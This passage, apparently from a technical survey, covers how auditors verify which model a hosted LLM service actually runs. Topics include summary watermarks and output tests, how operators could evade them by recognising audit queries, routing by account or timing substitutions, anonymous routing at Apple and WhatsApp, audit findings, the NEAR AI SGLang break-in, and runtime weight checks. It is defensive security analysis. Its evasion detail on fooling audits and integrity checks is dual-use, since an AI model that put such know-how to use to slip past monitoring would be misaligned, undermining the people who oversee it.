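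If the operator cooperates beforehand, the auditor can place a signal in the output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a design. It puts the signal in the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services now show next to the answer. For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. Later, the auditor counts the favoured words in a summary and checks whether the total fits the advertised model. The answer carries no mark, and its quality hardly changed in the paper's tests.

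With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of honest summaries, the test caught an average of 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. In the worst pairing of models, it caught 87.4%. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Unlike Mei and colleagues' test, this one classifies each response separately, so a small ρ does not weaken the evidence from a substituted response. However, a small ρ does mean that a larger share of flags are false. Among 1,000 responses at ρ = 1%, the auditor would expect about ten correct flags and ten false ones, so a single flag would be right only about half the time. The total of 20 flags would still be a reason to investigate, because an honest service would average about ten.

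Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap in the design. The test links the summary to a model but doesn't link the answer to the summary. An operator that produces the two separately can have the marked model write the summary and another model write the answer. Closing that gap requires a mechanism that ties the answer to the summary, or attestation of the machine that produces both.

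The signal can also be lost or forged. Rewriting the summaries through another language reduced detection to 79% on average, and a model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the advertised one 63% of the time in the worst pairing. The test also defines a model by its family and size, so it is not designed to detect the replacement of the audited model with a retrained version of it.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

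All the detection rates above assume that the operator treats the auditor like any other customer. If the operator can recognise test queries, it can answer them with the advertised model, and the audit then provides no evidence of which model other customers receive.

Tests that rely on unusual prompts are the most vulnerable to detection. Zhang, Zhang and Qin trained a simple filter to spot requests for random numbers. It flagged all 13 undisguised prompts and three of four disguised ones. Another filter, which looked at the form of the answers, missed the random bits completely when the prompt asked for them inside a line of a device log. The fingerprint still worked under every disguise, so an auditor who keeps changing the wording can keep evading fixed filters. Zhang, Zhang and Qin say the main unsolved threat is an operator that recognises the purpose of a request, whatever its wording.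 They suggest attaching the request for random characters to a real task, so that the operator would have to find it among ordinary traffic.

Zhu and colleagues avoid unusual prompts. They take questions from real chatbot conversations and send each one only once, as Mei and colleagues also do. This is a better defence, but they have not tested it against an operator that knows the method. Both teams also drew on public collections of conversations, which an operator could look up, so a working auditor would need new, unpublished prompts. An operator could also identify the tests, however ordinary the questions, if they came from an account or address that it knew belonged to a testing company.

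*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) presents a cryptographic method designed for fairness audits. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of possible queries. The auditor then obtains answers to a random selection of them through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries without revealing which ones. Because the provider cannot tell which queries the auditor chose, it has to behave well across the whole set.

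This only partly solves the problem of model substitution, because the provider still knows the set and could answer everything in it with the audited model while serving users a different one. The method would be more useful if the set consisted of answers that users had already received and the provider could no longer change, but nobody in these studies has built that version.

### Routing by topic or account

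An operator can save money by substituting another model on randomly chosen queries, but one with a different motive has no reason to choose them at random. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by defining the problem with a function *q*(*x*) instead of a fixed share. The function gives the probability of substitution for prompt *x* and may also depend on earlier interactions. Their experiments, like those of Mei and colleagues, use a fixed share.

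Suppose one topic accounts for 0.1% of all requests, and the operator substitutes half of the answers on it. The overall substitution rate ρ is then 0.05%, and an auditor sending random queries needs 5,990 of them for a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer. An auditor who queries only that topic needs five. Audits should therefore include extra queries on subjects where an operator might have a reason to interfere, such as elections or the operator's own conduct. These extra queries help only with the topics that auditors think to include.

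Timing can also make substitution harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated a service that substituted 30% of its answers in consecutive runs instead of scattering them. With runs averaging 16 requests, the detection rate of an 80-query audit fell from 100% to 77%, because neighbouring queries no longer gave independent evidence. Spreading the queries over many sessions and days reduces the problem.

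Substitution is much harder to detect when the operator routes by account. Random checks across all users' traffic would rarely include a targeted user's queries, and an auditor using its own accounts would never see them. For that auditor, ρ is zero however many queries it sends.

Because Mei and colleagues' method works on ordinary prompts, someone with the weights could in principle apply it to a few hundred answers that a targeted user had already received. Mei and colleagues did not test it on long personal conversations, and the user would first have to suspect something. Anonymous routing, which hides the user's identity from the operator, does not depend on that suspicion.

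### Using output tests alongside attestation

Output tests do not depend on the hardware. An operator could forge an attestation with a stolen signing key, but the key would not help another model's answers pass the tests. The tests also cover the path each request actually takes. If a gateway sends all its traffic to a cheaper model outside the attested machines, an auditor who sends ordinary requests through that gateway has a good chance of noticing the substitution.

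A failed audit is fairly strong evidence against a service. The honest service with the highest false-alarm rate in Mei and colleagues' study would fail two independent audits in a row only about 0.5% of the time. A service that fails could still be running an unusual configuration that the auditor had not allowed for. The next step is therefore to ask the operator about its settings, or to recompute a sample of requests if the operator will provide its logs.

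Passing is much weaker evidence. A service that answered a tenth of its requests with the previous Qwen release from the outside provider would pass two-thirds of the 200-request audits on short answers. Even a perfect result would show only that the answers looked like the advertised model's, not which file produced them. Output tests are therefore best at catching operators who cut costs across much of their traffic, and they cannot replace attestation for users whom an operator might single out.

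Attestation could also make the tests more useful for closed models. The test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin requires a trusted source of the advertised model's answers, and for a closed model the only source is usually the company being tested. A machine attested to be running the audited weights could supply those answers without revealing the weights. An auditor could then compare them with the answers customers get through the company's app, its API and outside resellers.

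## Singling out users: anonymous routing at Apple and WhatsApp

A gateway can usually identify who sent each request, because the request arrives with an account name and an IP address. The operator can therefore send one person's requests to a different machine. Apple and Meta have each built an AI service meant to make this impossible. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Meta's Private Processing summarises messages and suggests wording in WhatsApp. Both companies wanted to stop anyone from reading a chosen person's data, but an operator could also use this kind of routing to give that person a different model.

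### Why the choice of machine matters

If the client checks attestation and refuses to send a request when the check fails, the operator can't divert the request to an ordinary server. It needs a machine that passes the check despite being compromised, perhaps because someone has tampered with its hardware. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its system, assumes that a sophisticated attacker could compromise a few machines this way. Apple therefore requires non-targetability, which means that an attacker should be unable to target particular users without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.

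Suppose an operator has compromised one in every 1,000 machines. If the operator can steer requests, it can send all of the target's requests to those machines. With random routing, the chance that at least one of the target's next 100 requests reaches a compromised machine is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. To receive most of the target's traffic, the operator would have to compromise most of the machines, which is much harder to hide. Random routing also makes output tests more useful, because a gateway that cannot tell users apart must route an auditor's requests the same way as the target's.

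A compromised machine can still read the requests it receives, so it might recognise a person from the text and answer only that person differently. WhatsApp's summaries make this easier because the app sends the display names of the people in a chat along with their messages. Non-targetability reduces how often the target's requests reach such a machine, but it does not restrict what the machine does with them.

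### Apple's request path

Apple needs to verify that a request comes from an eligible device without learning which device sent it. It uses blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the server has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a secret number *d*. The device chooses a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m* · *r*ᵉ mod *N*. The server raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*ᵈ · *r* mod *N*. The device divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.

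Real keys have hundreds of digits, but with the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the server receives 7 and returns 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Anyone can confirm the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The server never received 5 or 14, so it cannot link the token to a device when the token is used later.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the client software on iPhones and Macs. They describe seven steps:

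1. The device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service.
2. The Identity Service issues a long-lived token showing that the device may use the system.
3. The device presents this token to a separate Apple service and asks for one-time tokens.
4. That service checks the long-lived token and returns a batch of one-time tokens. It can limit how many it issues.
5. The device encrypts its request, together with the long-lived token, and attaches a one-time token.
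6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token.
7. The machine that runs the model decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

Apple uses blind signatures for both kinds of token. From step 3 onwards, the device also sends its traffic through a relay that another company runs, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay receives the sender's IP address but cannot decrypt the message. The gateway can decrypt the outer layer but never receives the address.

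Before step 5, Apple's load balancer sends the device a small set of machines that are likely to be free. The device encrypts the request only to machines in that set whose attested software appears in a public transparency log. A compromised machine outside the set cannot read the request. The load balancer has no information about who the user is, so it can't pick a special set for one person. It could still favour a compromised machine for everyone, so Apple designed the selection to be statistically auditable, which means testers can check whether some machines come up too often.

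Dittmar and colleagues found that the devices do use this protocol, but that it leaves one link between requests. Each device derives its one-time tokens from its long-lived token and a random value. The machine that answers receives all three, so it can tell which of the requests it handles came from the same device. The link doesn't reveal a name, but if one request identifies its sender, a compromised machine could recognise that person's other requests and substitute a model for those too. To remove the link, Apple would have to make devices choose one-time tokens at random, as the Privacy Pass standard does, and also stop sending the long-lived token to the machine that answers, because a device reuses that token for successive requests.

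Apple's servers also skipped some documented checks. They accepted the same one-time token several times and did not verify the signature on the long-lived token. These gaps affect Apple's control over who uses the service more than they affect the targeting of individual users. Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publication. Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

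The service may also have expanded beyond Apple's 2024 description. A question on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, cites reports that the service now extends to NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres and asks whether the original guarantees still hold there.

### WhatsApp's request path

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes a similar path. The client first gets an anonymous token from Meta. It also gets the public keys it needs from Fastly, a company that delivers web content and runs the relay. It then connects as follows:

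1. The client puts the token and the first message of an encrypted connection inside a layer that only Meta's gateway can open, and sends the package to Fastly.
2. Fastly removes the IP address and forwards the package.
3. The gateway opens the outer layer, checks the token and chooses a machine according to region, cluster and load.
4. The machine returns an attestation containing the client's nonce. The client checks it, along with a signature from the internet company Cloudflare showing that the software is in a transparency log.
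5. If every check succeeds, the client sends the user's messages through a connection that only that machine's TEE can decrypt. Otherwise it closes the connection without sending them.

In both systems, no single party should be able to connect a person to a request:

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| First credential service (Apple or Meta) | Which user wants access | What the user later asks |
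| Apple's one-time token service | That an eligible device wants tokens | The user's identity and IP address |
| Relay (an outside company) | The IP address, and the timing and size of messages | The content of the request |
| Gateway (Apple or Meta) | That a valid token arrived, and the details needed for routing | The user's identity, IP address and text |
| Machine running the service | The text of the request | The user's identity and IP address, unless the text reveals them |

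Some WhatsApp features stop using the relay after the gateway has chosen a machine. Later requests travel directly through Meta's network, which may show Meta the user's IP address. Meta can't redirect these requests, because only the chosen machine can decrypt them. It could, however, break the connection and hope that the next machine chosen is a compromised one. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised, this would work within three attempts about 0.3% of the time, and would eventually work if attempts were unlimited. Meta says it strictly limits retries, sets a minimum size for the pool of machines and chooses later connections at random.

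### Keys and tokens that could identify a user

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants carried out the review in February 2025, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings from it. The first four concern ways people inside Meta could have singled out users. They are privacy findings, but each of these weaknesses could also have helped someone substitute a model, since an insider who could recognise a user's requests could send them to a compromised machine.

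| Finding | Severity | Property that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing the token keys | Medium | Clients could not tell whether everyone had the same key | Resolved: clients get the keys from Fastly |
| 2. Invalid tokens | Medium | Clients could not tell whether Meta had issued a token correctly | Resolved: clients require a proof with each token |
| 3. Changing the gateway's encryption keys | Medium | Clients could not tell whether everyone had the same key | Resolved: clients get the keys from Fastly |
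| 4. Selection by region | Informational | Location and timing could narrow down who sent a request | Unresolved |

Anonymity depends on everyone using the same keys. If Meta gave one user a unique key, it would know that any request made with that key came from that user, even if the relay hid the IP address. Before the repair, WhatsApp clients downloaded the token key from Meta about every two days and the encryption key every day, and Meta knew which user was downloading them.

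Fastly now distributes both keys. Meta still signs them, and the app contains the key for checking Meta's signatures, so Fastly can't replace them with its own. Hess and colleagues point out that using Fastly to distribute the encryption key requires no new trust, because the relay already fails if Fastly helps Meta.

Invalid tokens posed a similar problem, because a server could deliberately issue one user a faulty token and recognise that user when it failed. To prevent this, the server must prove that it made each token with the same key. WhatsApp's tokens use points on an elliptic curve, where *G* is a fixed public point, *k* is the server's secret and *Y* = *kG* is its public key. When the client sends a disguised value *B*, the server should return *kB*. A short mathematical proof shows that the server multiplied *B* by the same *k* that turns *G* into *Y*, without revealing *k*. The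 client rejects any token whose proof fails. The proof helps only if every user has the same *Y*, so the token keys have to come from Fastly too.

Selection by region is harder to fix because it doesn't involve a faulty key. WhatsApp traffic enters Meta's network through the nearest of roughly 100 locations, so a user is hidden only among people in the same region who use the service during the same period. If one user in 2,000 is active, that group is 1,000 people in a region of two million users, but only ten in a region of 20,000. The interval between fetching a token and first using it was also fairly regular, so someone with records of both events could narrow the group further.

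Hess and colleagues recommended that no employee have both sets of permissions, and that Meta eventually randomise how long tokens last. Meta replied that it planned to change how clients fetch and use tokens, and that such matching would become difficult once many people used the service. The second claim is plausible for busy regions but less reassuring for quiet ones. Meta's October 2026 description still lists region among the factors that determine the choice of machine.

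A second security company, NCC Group, reached a similar conclusion about the encryption keys. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing the system, and their *Security and Privacy Assessment* lists Meta's control of those keys among the three most notable of its 21 findings. Meta fixed the problem, and the reviewers judged attacks on individual users infeasible unless Meta colludes with an outside company such as Fastly or Cloudflare.

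That condition matters because Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the assurance ultimately rests on the reputational damage these companies would suffer if they were caught helping to target a user. Trail of Bits excluded collusion between Fastly and Meta from the scope of its review. Apple's design has the same dependency. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the operators of Apple's relay and notes that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and direct that person's requests to a compromised machine.

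### Why special builds have to appear in a public log

An operator could also write a version of the server software that recognises one person from the text and gives that person a different model. Uncompromised hardware would attest to this software accurately, and anonymous routing would not prevent the targeting. The client therefore needs to check that the software is not a secret build.

In both systems, the client refuses to send a request unless the build's measurement appears in a transparency log that outsiders can inspect. An operator who wants to target one user with a special build would therefore have to register it there. Anonymous routing also prevents the operator from directing only that user's requests to the build, so the operator would have to run it on machines that serve many other people.

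The protection is weaker than an advance check, because outsiders may not get to examine the software until after people have used it. Apple promises to publish each build within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out. Meta can also delay publication, typically by up to 90 days, when a build contains security fixes that other companies have not yet announced. Until a build is published, researchers can see that it exists but not what it does.

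Even then, a harmful change can be hard to find. Hess and colleagues warn that changing a single instruction could add a back door. Neither company offers fully reproducible builds, so reviewers cannot confirm that the published source code produces the software in the log. Someone also has to watch the log, and Hess and colleagues recommend public tools that automatically collect, check and archive its entries.

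The log has to show everyone the same history. Apple describes its log as tamper-proof, meaning nobody can remove an entry without detection. Meta describes WhatsApp's as a simple log maintained by Cloudflare, without the linked hashes (a Merkle tree) that would let outsiders check its history mathematically. Cloudflare could therefore sign a build for Meta and hide the entry. An early version of the WhatsApp client also accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, which Meta has fixed.

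The most important gap for model substitution is that a model can be logged without being audited. Meta logs a hash of each model's weights but keeps the weights and system prompts private. The WhatsApp client checks the first machine, and that machine checks the ones that run the models. These checks accept any current log entry in the correct category rather than requiring a particular model's hash, so Meta could register two models at once and both would pass. To close this gap, the client would need to require that the model's hash match the one in an auditor's published record. Users can already export reports with attestation details for every TEE that handled their data, so two people who suspected different treatment could compare their reports.

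The logs also don't cover the software on the user's phone. Apple and Meta write the client software for their own services, and a special version of the app could skip every check. Trail of Bits excluded from its review the case where an attacker distributes different versions of WhatsApp to different people, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that users rely on the app stores to supply the authentic version. Publishing each app release in a log, and having phones refuse unlisted releases, would extend the same defence to the client.

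These measures protect someone who doesn't want a substitute model and whose client refuses one. A person who wants the unaudited model can bypass the tokens, the relay and the log by using different software to connect to another server.

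## Changes after the measurement: the WhatsApp audit and the NEAR AI break-in

An attestation describes what the machine had loaded when the hardware measured it, but an answer depends on what the machine is running when the request arrives. Security engineers call these moments the time of check and the time of use. If something changes between them, even a client that correctly checks every connection and log entry can get an answer from a system that nobody approved.

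A system can change after it is measured because the machine loads something that the measurement leaves out, such as a settings file, or because someone alters the software or the model while it is running. Gloria Z points out that the measured image can contain a program that never runs, and that a compromised operating system could swap programs or edit settings after start-up. Reviewers found gaps of the first kind in WhatsApp's system in 2025, before its launch. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a gap of the second kind at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to open models. Both cases concern privacy, but anyone who can run their own code beside a model can usually change the model too.

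### Inputs that WhatsApp's measurement left out

Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system on the assumption that an attacker might be a Meta employee with access to the machines. The same assumption applies when the operator is the one suspected of substituting a model. The company finished its report in August 2025 and drew out the main lessons in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026. Of the 28 issues, Meta fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight and gave its reasons for each. Hess and colleagues break the results down by severity:

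| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Three of the eight high-severity issues directly involve the gap between check and use. The other five concern reused attestation reports, false firmware versions, chips of uncertain origin, unmonitored test logs and GPUs whose reports nobody checked.

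The first of the three, TOB-WAPI-13, involved a disk that the host machine supplies and a WhatsApp TEE reads when it starts. The measurement did not cover this disk. One file on it set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Some of these can make a program load extra code, so an insider could have run code with full control of the TEE while the attestation still matched its reference value. Hess and colleagues describe the consequence as a loss of privacy, because the code could copy users' messages. The code could also have passed the messages to a different model and returned that model's answers.

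Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. These limits keep code out but would not necessarily prevent substitution. If a permitted variable selected a model or switched off a filter, a value within the limits could change the answers. Hess and colleagues report no such variable, but an auditor would still need to know what each permitted variable does.

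TOB-WAPI-17 involved the tables that tell an operating system which devices a computer has and how to use them. The host supplies these tables to a virtual machine, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The measurement did not cover the tables either. In a test, a program in a table for a nonexistent device wrote data into the TEE's memory. An insider could have used this access to read messages. They could also have altered the software that loads and runs the model, and so substituted a different model.

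Meta fixed this flaw with a new bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the hardware now measures that hash. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta also publish the tables, since outsiders cannot tell from a hash what a table does.

Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta measured its hardware tables and treated its settings as potentially hostile. Both approaches can work for a privacy service, but measurement protects better against substitution because it reveals any change to an input, including one that no filter would block.

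### Why outsiders need to rebuild the software

Finding TOB-WAPI-18 concerns whether outsiders can find out what the measured software does. At the time of the review, an engineer compiled the bootloader by hand, and Meta's systems fetched the compiled file from internal storage. One developer could have replaced that file without getting a colleague's approval or leaving a lasting record.

Hess and colleagues describe a bootloader that compares only part of a hash when it checks the next piece of software. It would pass ordinary tests and have a proper entry in the transparency log, but it would let an insider load different software later. The standard for WhatsApp's system is that outsiders should eventually discover any malicious code, but the reviewers thought that even Meta's security engineers would probably never discover a change like this.

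Meta now builds its images automatically and records where each component came from. Every program in an image either comes from source code under version control or appears on a list of approved hashes. The machine that runs the main model now uses vLLM, an open-source model server, instead of Meta's own software. These changes make it harder for one employee to act alone. Outsiders still cannot rebuild the whole image, so the reviewers counted the issue as only partly fixed.

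### Flaws in the check of the model files

The reviewers rated two issues with the logged hashes of the weights and system prompts as low severity. Both would matter much more to someone checking which model WhatsApp serves.

In the first, TOB-WAPI-23, the TEE compared these files with their log entries before the main service started, but the service started even if the comparison failed. When the reviewers altered a file, the checking program printed an error and the service ran normally. The TEE could therefore have served weights missing from the log, and users had no way to notice. Nobody reports that anyone exploited this. Meta fixed the flaw, and in a later test the service did not start when the comparison failed.

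Meta has not fixed the second, TOB-WAPI-19. To log a package of files, Meta hashes each file, places the hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashes the result:

package hash = H(H(file 1) ‖ H(file 2) ‖ …)

The package hash does not include the file names themselves, so someone could rename files without changing the hash, as long as the files stayed in the same order. A package might contain a spare file that reviewers ignored because the software did not use it, and renaming could make the software load that file as the model.

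Meta replied that these packages cannot bring unmeasured code into the TEE and that its internal controls limit the risk. This reasonably addresses privacy, since weights alone cannot copy messages to an outside server. It does not rule out substitution, because different weights can change the model's answers without any extra code. Packing the files into one archive that preserves their names, and hashing that archive, would fix this.

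Meta's model files could once contain code as well, because the original software loaded weights in a format that can run code when opened. A file that looked like data could therefore have changed the software after the measurement. Meta removed this risk by switching to vLLM. A similar weakness, in a function for updating weights, contributed to the attack on NEAR AI.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

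NEAR AI runs its models inside TEEs with SGLang, an open-source model server. SGLang has a control function that replaces a model's weights without a restart. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that this function can run code contained in the data it receives, so SGLang's developers intended it to require an administrator password. NEAR AI's published configuration never set one. Only NEAR AI's proxy, which decrypts users' requests and passes them to SGLang, protected the function, and the proxy also had a flaw.

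| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From July | teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, reviews each of NEAR AI's software images |
| August | Its reviews note that SGLang's control functions require no password |
| September | They note that only the proxy separates those functions from outside requests |
| 6–8 November | An attacker gets a request past the proxy to a control function and runs code on a model server |
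| 8 November | The attacker is in a position to watch users' requests on that server |
| 9 November | NEAR AI publishes an account and says it has fixed all its model servers |

According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, which even the company is not supposed to be able to read. The attacker moved from that server into other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the company's TEEs. Two customers' access keys also appeared in logs. The company found no sign that the attacker opened the conversations stored in the chat product or the files uploaded to it.

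NEAR AI revoked all active sessions, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), by 10 November the company had not named the affected versions of SGLang or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. It also had not said whether those requests included chats from the Brave browser's assistant, which uses NEAR AI's machines.

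This was a privacy failure, and none of these accounts reports that the attacker changed a model. But the function's purpose is to replace the weights, so it is about as clear a route to substitution as a model server could have. Using it changes neither the launch measurement nor a hash of the weights that the server calculated at start-up, so clients would go on accepting the machine.

A password would have been a sensible defence against outsiders, but it does not stop the operator, who chooses it. If the concern is that NEAR AI or any other provider might serve an unaudited model, the server should not be able to replace its weights at all.

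teemoon's reviews came close to preventing the attack. They had identified the missing password and the dependence on the proxy. They missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy would let an outside request through. Miller adds that, apart from one 2025 audit of dstack, a toolkit underneath NEAR AI's system, no professional auditor had examined this software. A published warning also does little for users unless someone acts on it. Clients could have rejected the flagged version until NEAR AI set a password or removed the function, which would have turned the reviewers' warning into a condition of service.

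### Measuring inputs and removing update functions

The most direct fix for a flaw like WhatsApp's is to measure every input. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, another company that sells private AI services, does this. Tinfoil's launch measurement covers a configuration file and the first program to run. That program enforces the configuration, checks the attached GPUs and adds the results to the attestation report.

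The weights need similar treatment because they arrive after launch. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the hash into the attestation evidence. This proposal, which is separate from Schnabl and colleagues' similarly named design, also uses the operating system's log of the files it loads.

None of this would have stopped the attack on NEAR AI. A measurement can be complete and accurate even if the server it identifies has an open control function. And if an attacker makes a running program execute new code directly in memory, the operating system may not load a new file, in which case its log would contain no record of the code.

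Removing the update function fixes this flaw. The operator then has to restart the server to load another model, and the restart produces a new hash for clients to check. This is less convenient for a provider that updates its models often, which would have to start new machines, wait for them to load the weights and then move users across. Other bugs could also remain, and an attacker who found a different way to run code inside the TEE could still overwrite the weights.

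Making the weights' memory read-only after loading adds some protection, because an ordinary error in the server then can't overwrite them. But the operating system can reverse that setting, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can still change the weights.

### Repeating the check

Requesting a new attestation every few minutes does little on its own to detect changes made after start-up, because the hardware signs the same launch measurement each time until the machine restarts. A new report would show that the machine had restarted with different software, but not that someone had replaced the weights in memory.

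WhatsApp's log entries have a similar limit. Since the review, clients have rejected a proof for a machine's software once the proof is three weeks old. This stops an operator from bringing back an old version with known flaws, but doesn't detect changes to a machine running a current version.

Repeated attestation becomes useful if the machine restarts from the measured image each time, which removes anything an attacker had changed in memory. It is also useful if the measured software hashes the weights again each time and includes the result in the new report, along with a fresh nonce from the client. The client should then close the connection if the hash is wrong or the report does not arrive.

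Hashing the weights again takes a long time for large models. *BridgeHammer* (2026) studies how one program can corrupt another program's weights in memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics chip. Its defence hashes the weights in memory just before the model first uses them, and stops if the hash is wrong. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for a model with 262 kilobytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 megabytes. The time grows in proportion to model size, so at the same speed 100 gigabytes would take over 13 minutes. The prototype also runs the check only once, at deployment, so it would miss later changes.

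Faster hardware shortens hashing. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues reached, hashing 100 gigabytes would take three minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also give a time of several minutes on an ordinary processor. They propose hashing on the GPU, where memory is much faster, and say this reduces the time to seconds.

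Moving the check to the GPU also closes a smaller gap. If the processor hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU, someone with access to the connection or to the GPU's memory could alter them on the way. But in Spoczynski and Melara's 2025 prototype, the hardware could not yet attest to a hash computed on the GPU. They expected Intel's technology for extending a TEE to attached devices to make this possible.

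### How the interval limits undetected changes

Spoczynski and Melara's example configuration checks a running model every 30 seconds. If checks start every *T* seconds and each takes *c* seconds, a lasting change to the weights can go undetected for at most *T* + *c* seconds. The worst case is a change made just after a check has read the weights, because the next check starts up to *T* seconds later and takes *c* seconds to finish.

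The table applies this to an imaginary server that gives 20 answers a second and pauses for three seconds each time it checks the weights. For simplicity, the answers are counted as if the server never paused.

| Time between checks | Longest undetected change | Answers affected, at most | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33 seconds | 660 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 3 seconds | 6,060 | 1% |
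| 1 hour | 1 hour 3 seconds | 72,060 | 0.08% |
| No further checks in 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 48 million | Almost none |

Even an hourly check is therefore far better than a single check at start-up, and it takes very little computing time. If the same check took three minutes on an ordinary processor, it could not run every 30 seconds.

These limits apply only to changes that last. An operator who knows the schedule could restore the audited weights before each check. Random timing makes this harder. If checks arrive at random, on average once every *T* seconds, the chance that none starts during a substitution lasting *d* seconds is

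P(missed) = e^(−*d*/*T*).

If random checks are 30 seconds apart on average, a substitution lasting 90 seconds goes undetected about 5% of the time, but one lasting ten seconds goes undetected 72% of the time. Ten substitutions of ten seconds each would all go undetected only about 4% of the time. Random checks are therefore good at catching long or repeated substitutions, but they would usually miss a single substituted answer to one person.

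Checking only part of the model each time also reduces the overhead. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models on users' own devices. A timer inside the TEE regularly triggers a check of a few selected layers (the successive stages of calculation in a model). If the check finds a mismatch, the device stops the model.

Partial checks are more likely to detect a change that affects more of the model. Suppose a checker picks four of a model's 32 layers at random each time. If the operator has changed the weights in every layer, the first check will detect it. If the operator has altered only one layer, each check has a one in eight chance of including it, so the checker needs 23 checks for a 95% chance of detection. At 30-second intervals, that takes more than 11 minutes.

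These checks work only if the attacker cannot interfere with the checker. At NEAR AI, the attacker ran code inside the model server, and a checker built into that program might have reported the old hash. The checker needs to run separately, with more privileges than the model server. AMD's TEEs provide different privilege levels within one virtual machine, and Hess and colleagues recommended using the highest level to measure WhatsApp's hardware tables. A checker could also run at that level.

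An outside auditor could also test the memory directly. Gloria Z describes challenges in which a GPU must quickly complete a calculation that uses the weights. If the weights were not in its fast memory, the answer would arrive too late. Passing would show that the audited weights were in memory at that moment, but the GPU might also hold another model and use it to answer users.

### Checking the weights as the model uses them

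To protect a single answer, the server has to check the weights while the model is producing that answer. One method uses a hash tree. The server divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. Dividing 100 gigabytes of weights into four-megabyte blocks gives 25,000 blocks and about 15 levels of pairing. The server can then check any block by hashing it and combining the result with about 15 stored hashes, without reading the rest of the file. This works well when the weights are in read-only storage and the server checks each block as it reads it.

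Once the weights are in memory, however, a model reads them again for every token, and repeating a full cryptographic check each time would be slow. *SILK* (2026) proposes building the check into the chip that runs the model. The chip authenticates weights as they arrive from memory and withholds its results until the check finishes. To save space, the design stores some of the check's data in the least significant bits of the weights, which slightly changes their values. An auditor would therefore have to examine the adjusted weights, because their hash would differ from that of the original weights.

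This kind of check is meant to protect memory and connections that an attacker can reach from outside the chip. It would help on hardware such as the H100, which does not encrypt its own memory. It would probably not stop an operator from loading new weights through an approved update function, because the chip would authenticate them just as it did the old ones.

A server can also produce evidence for a verifier to check later. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the server creates short cryptographic commitments to the model's internal state as it generates an answer, and it cannot change the committed values afterwards. A verifier can use these commitments to detect altered layers, and producing them added less than 1% to the server's work on recent open models. Because the evidence belongs to a particular answer, the operator gains nothing by restoring the correct weights a few seconds later.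 Someone still has to check the commitments, and a user may read the answer before the check finds a problem.

Even perfect protection of the weights does not cover all the data that affects answers. Model servers keep a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, and requests that begin with the same text can share it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) shows that corruption in this cache can affect one request after another, because servers reuse the stored results without checking them. The proposed fix is to hash each block of the cache when the server stores it and check the hash at every reuse. If the hash has changed, the server discards the block and recalculates it from the original text and the model's weights.

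## Paths that attestation does not cover: a gateway and a developer mode

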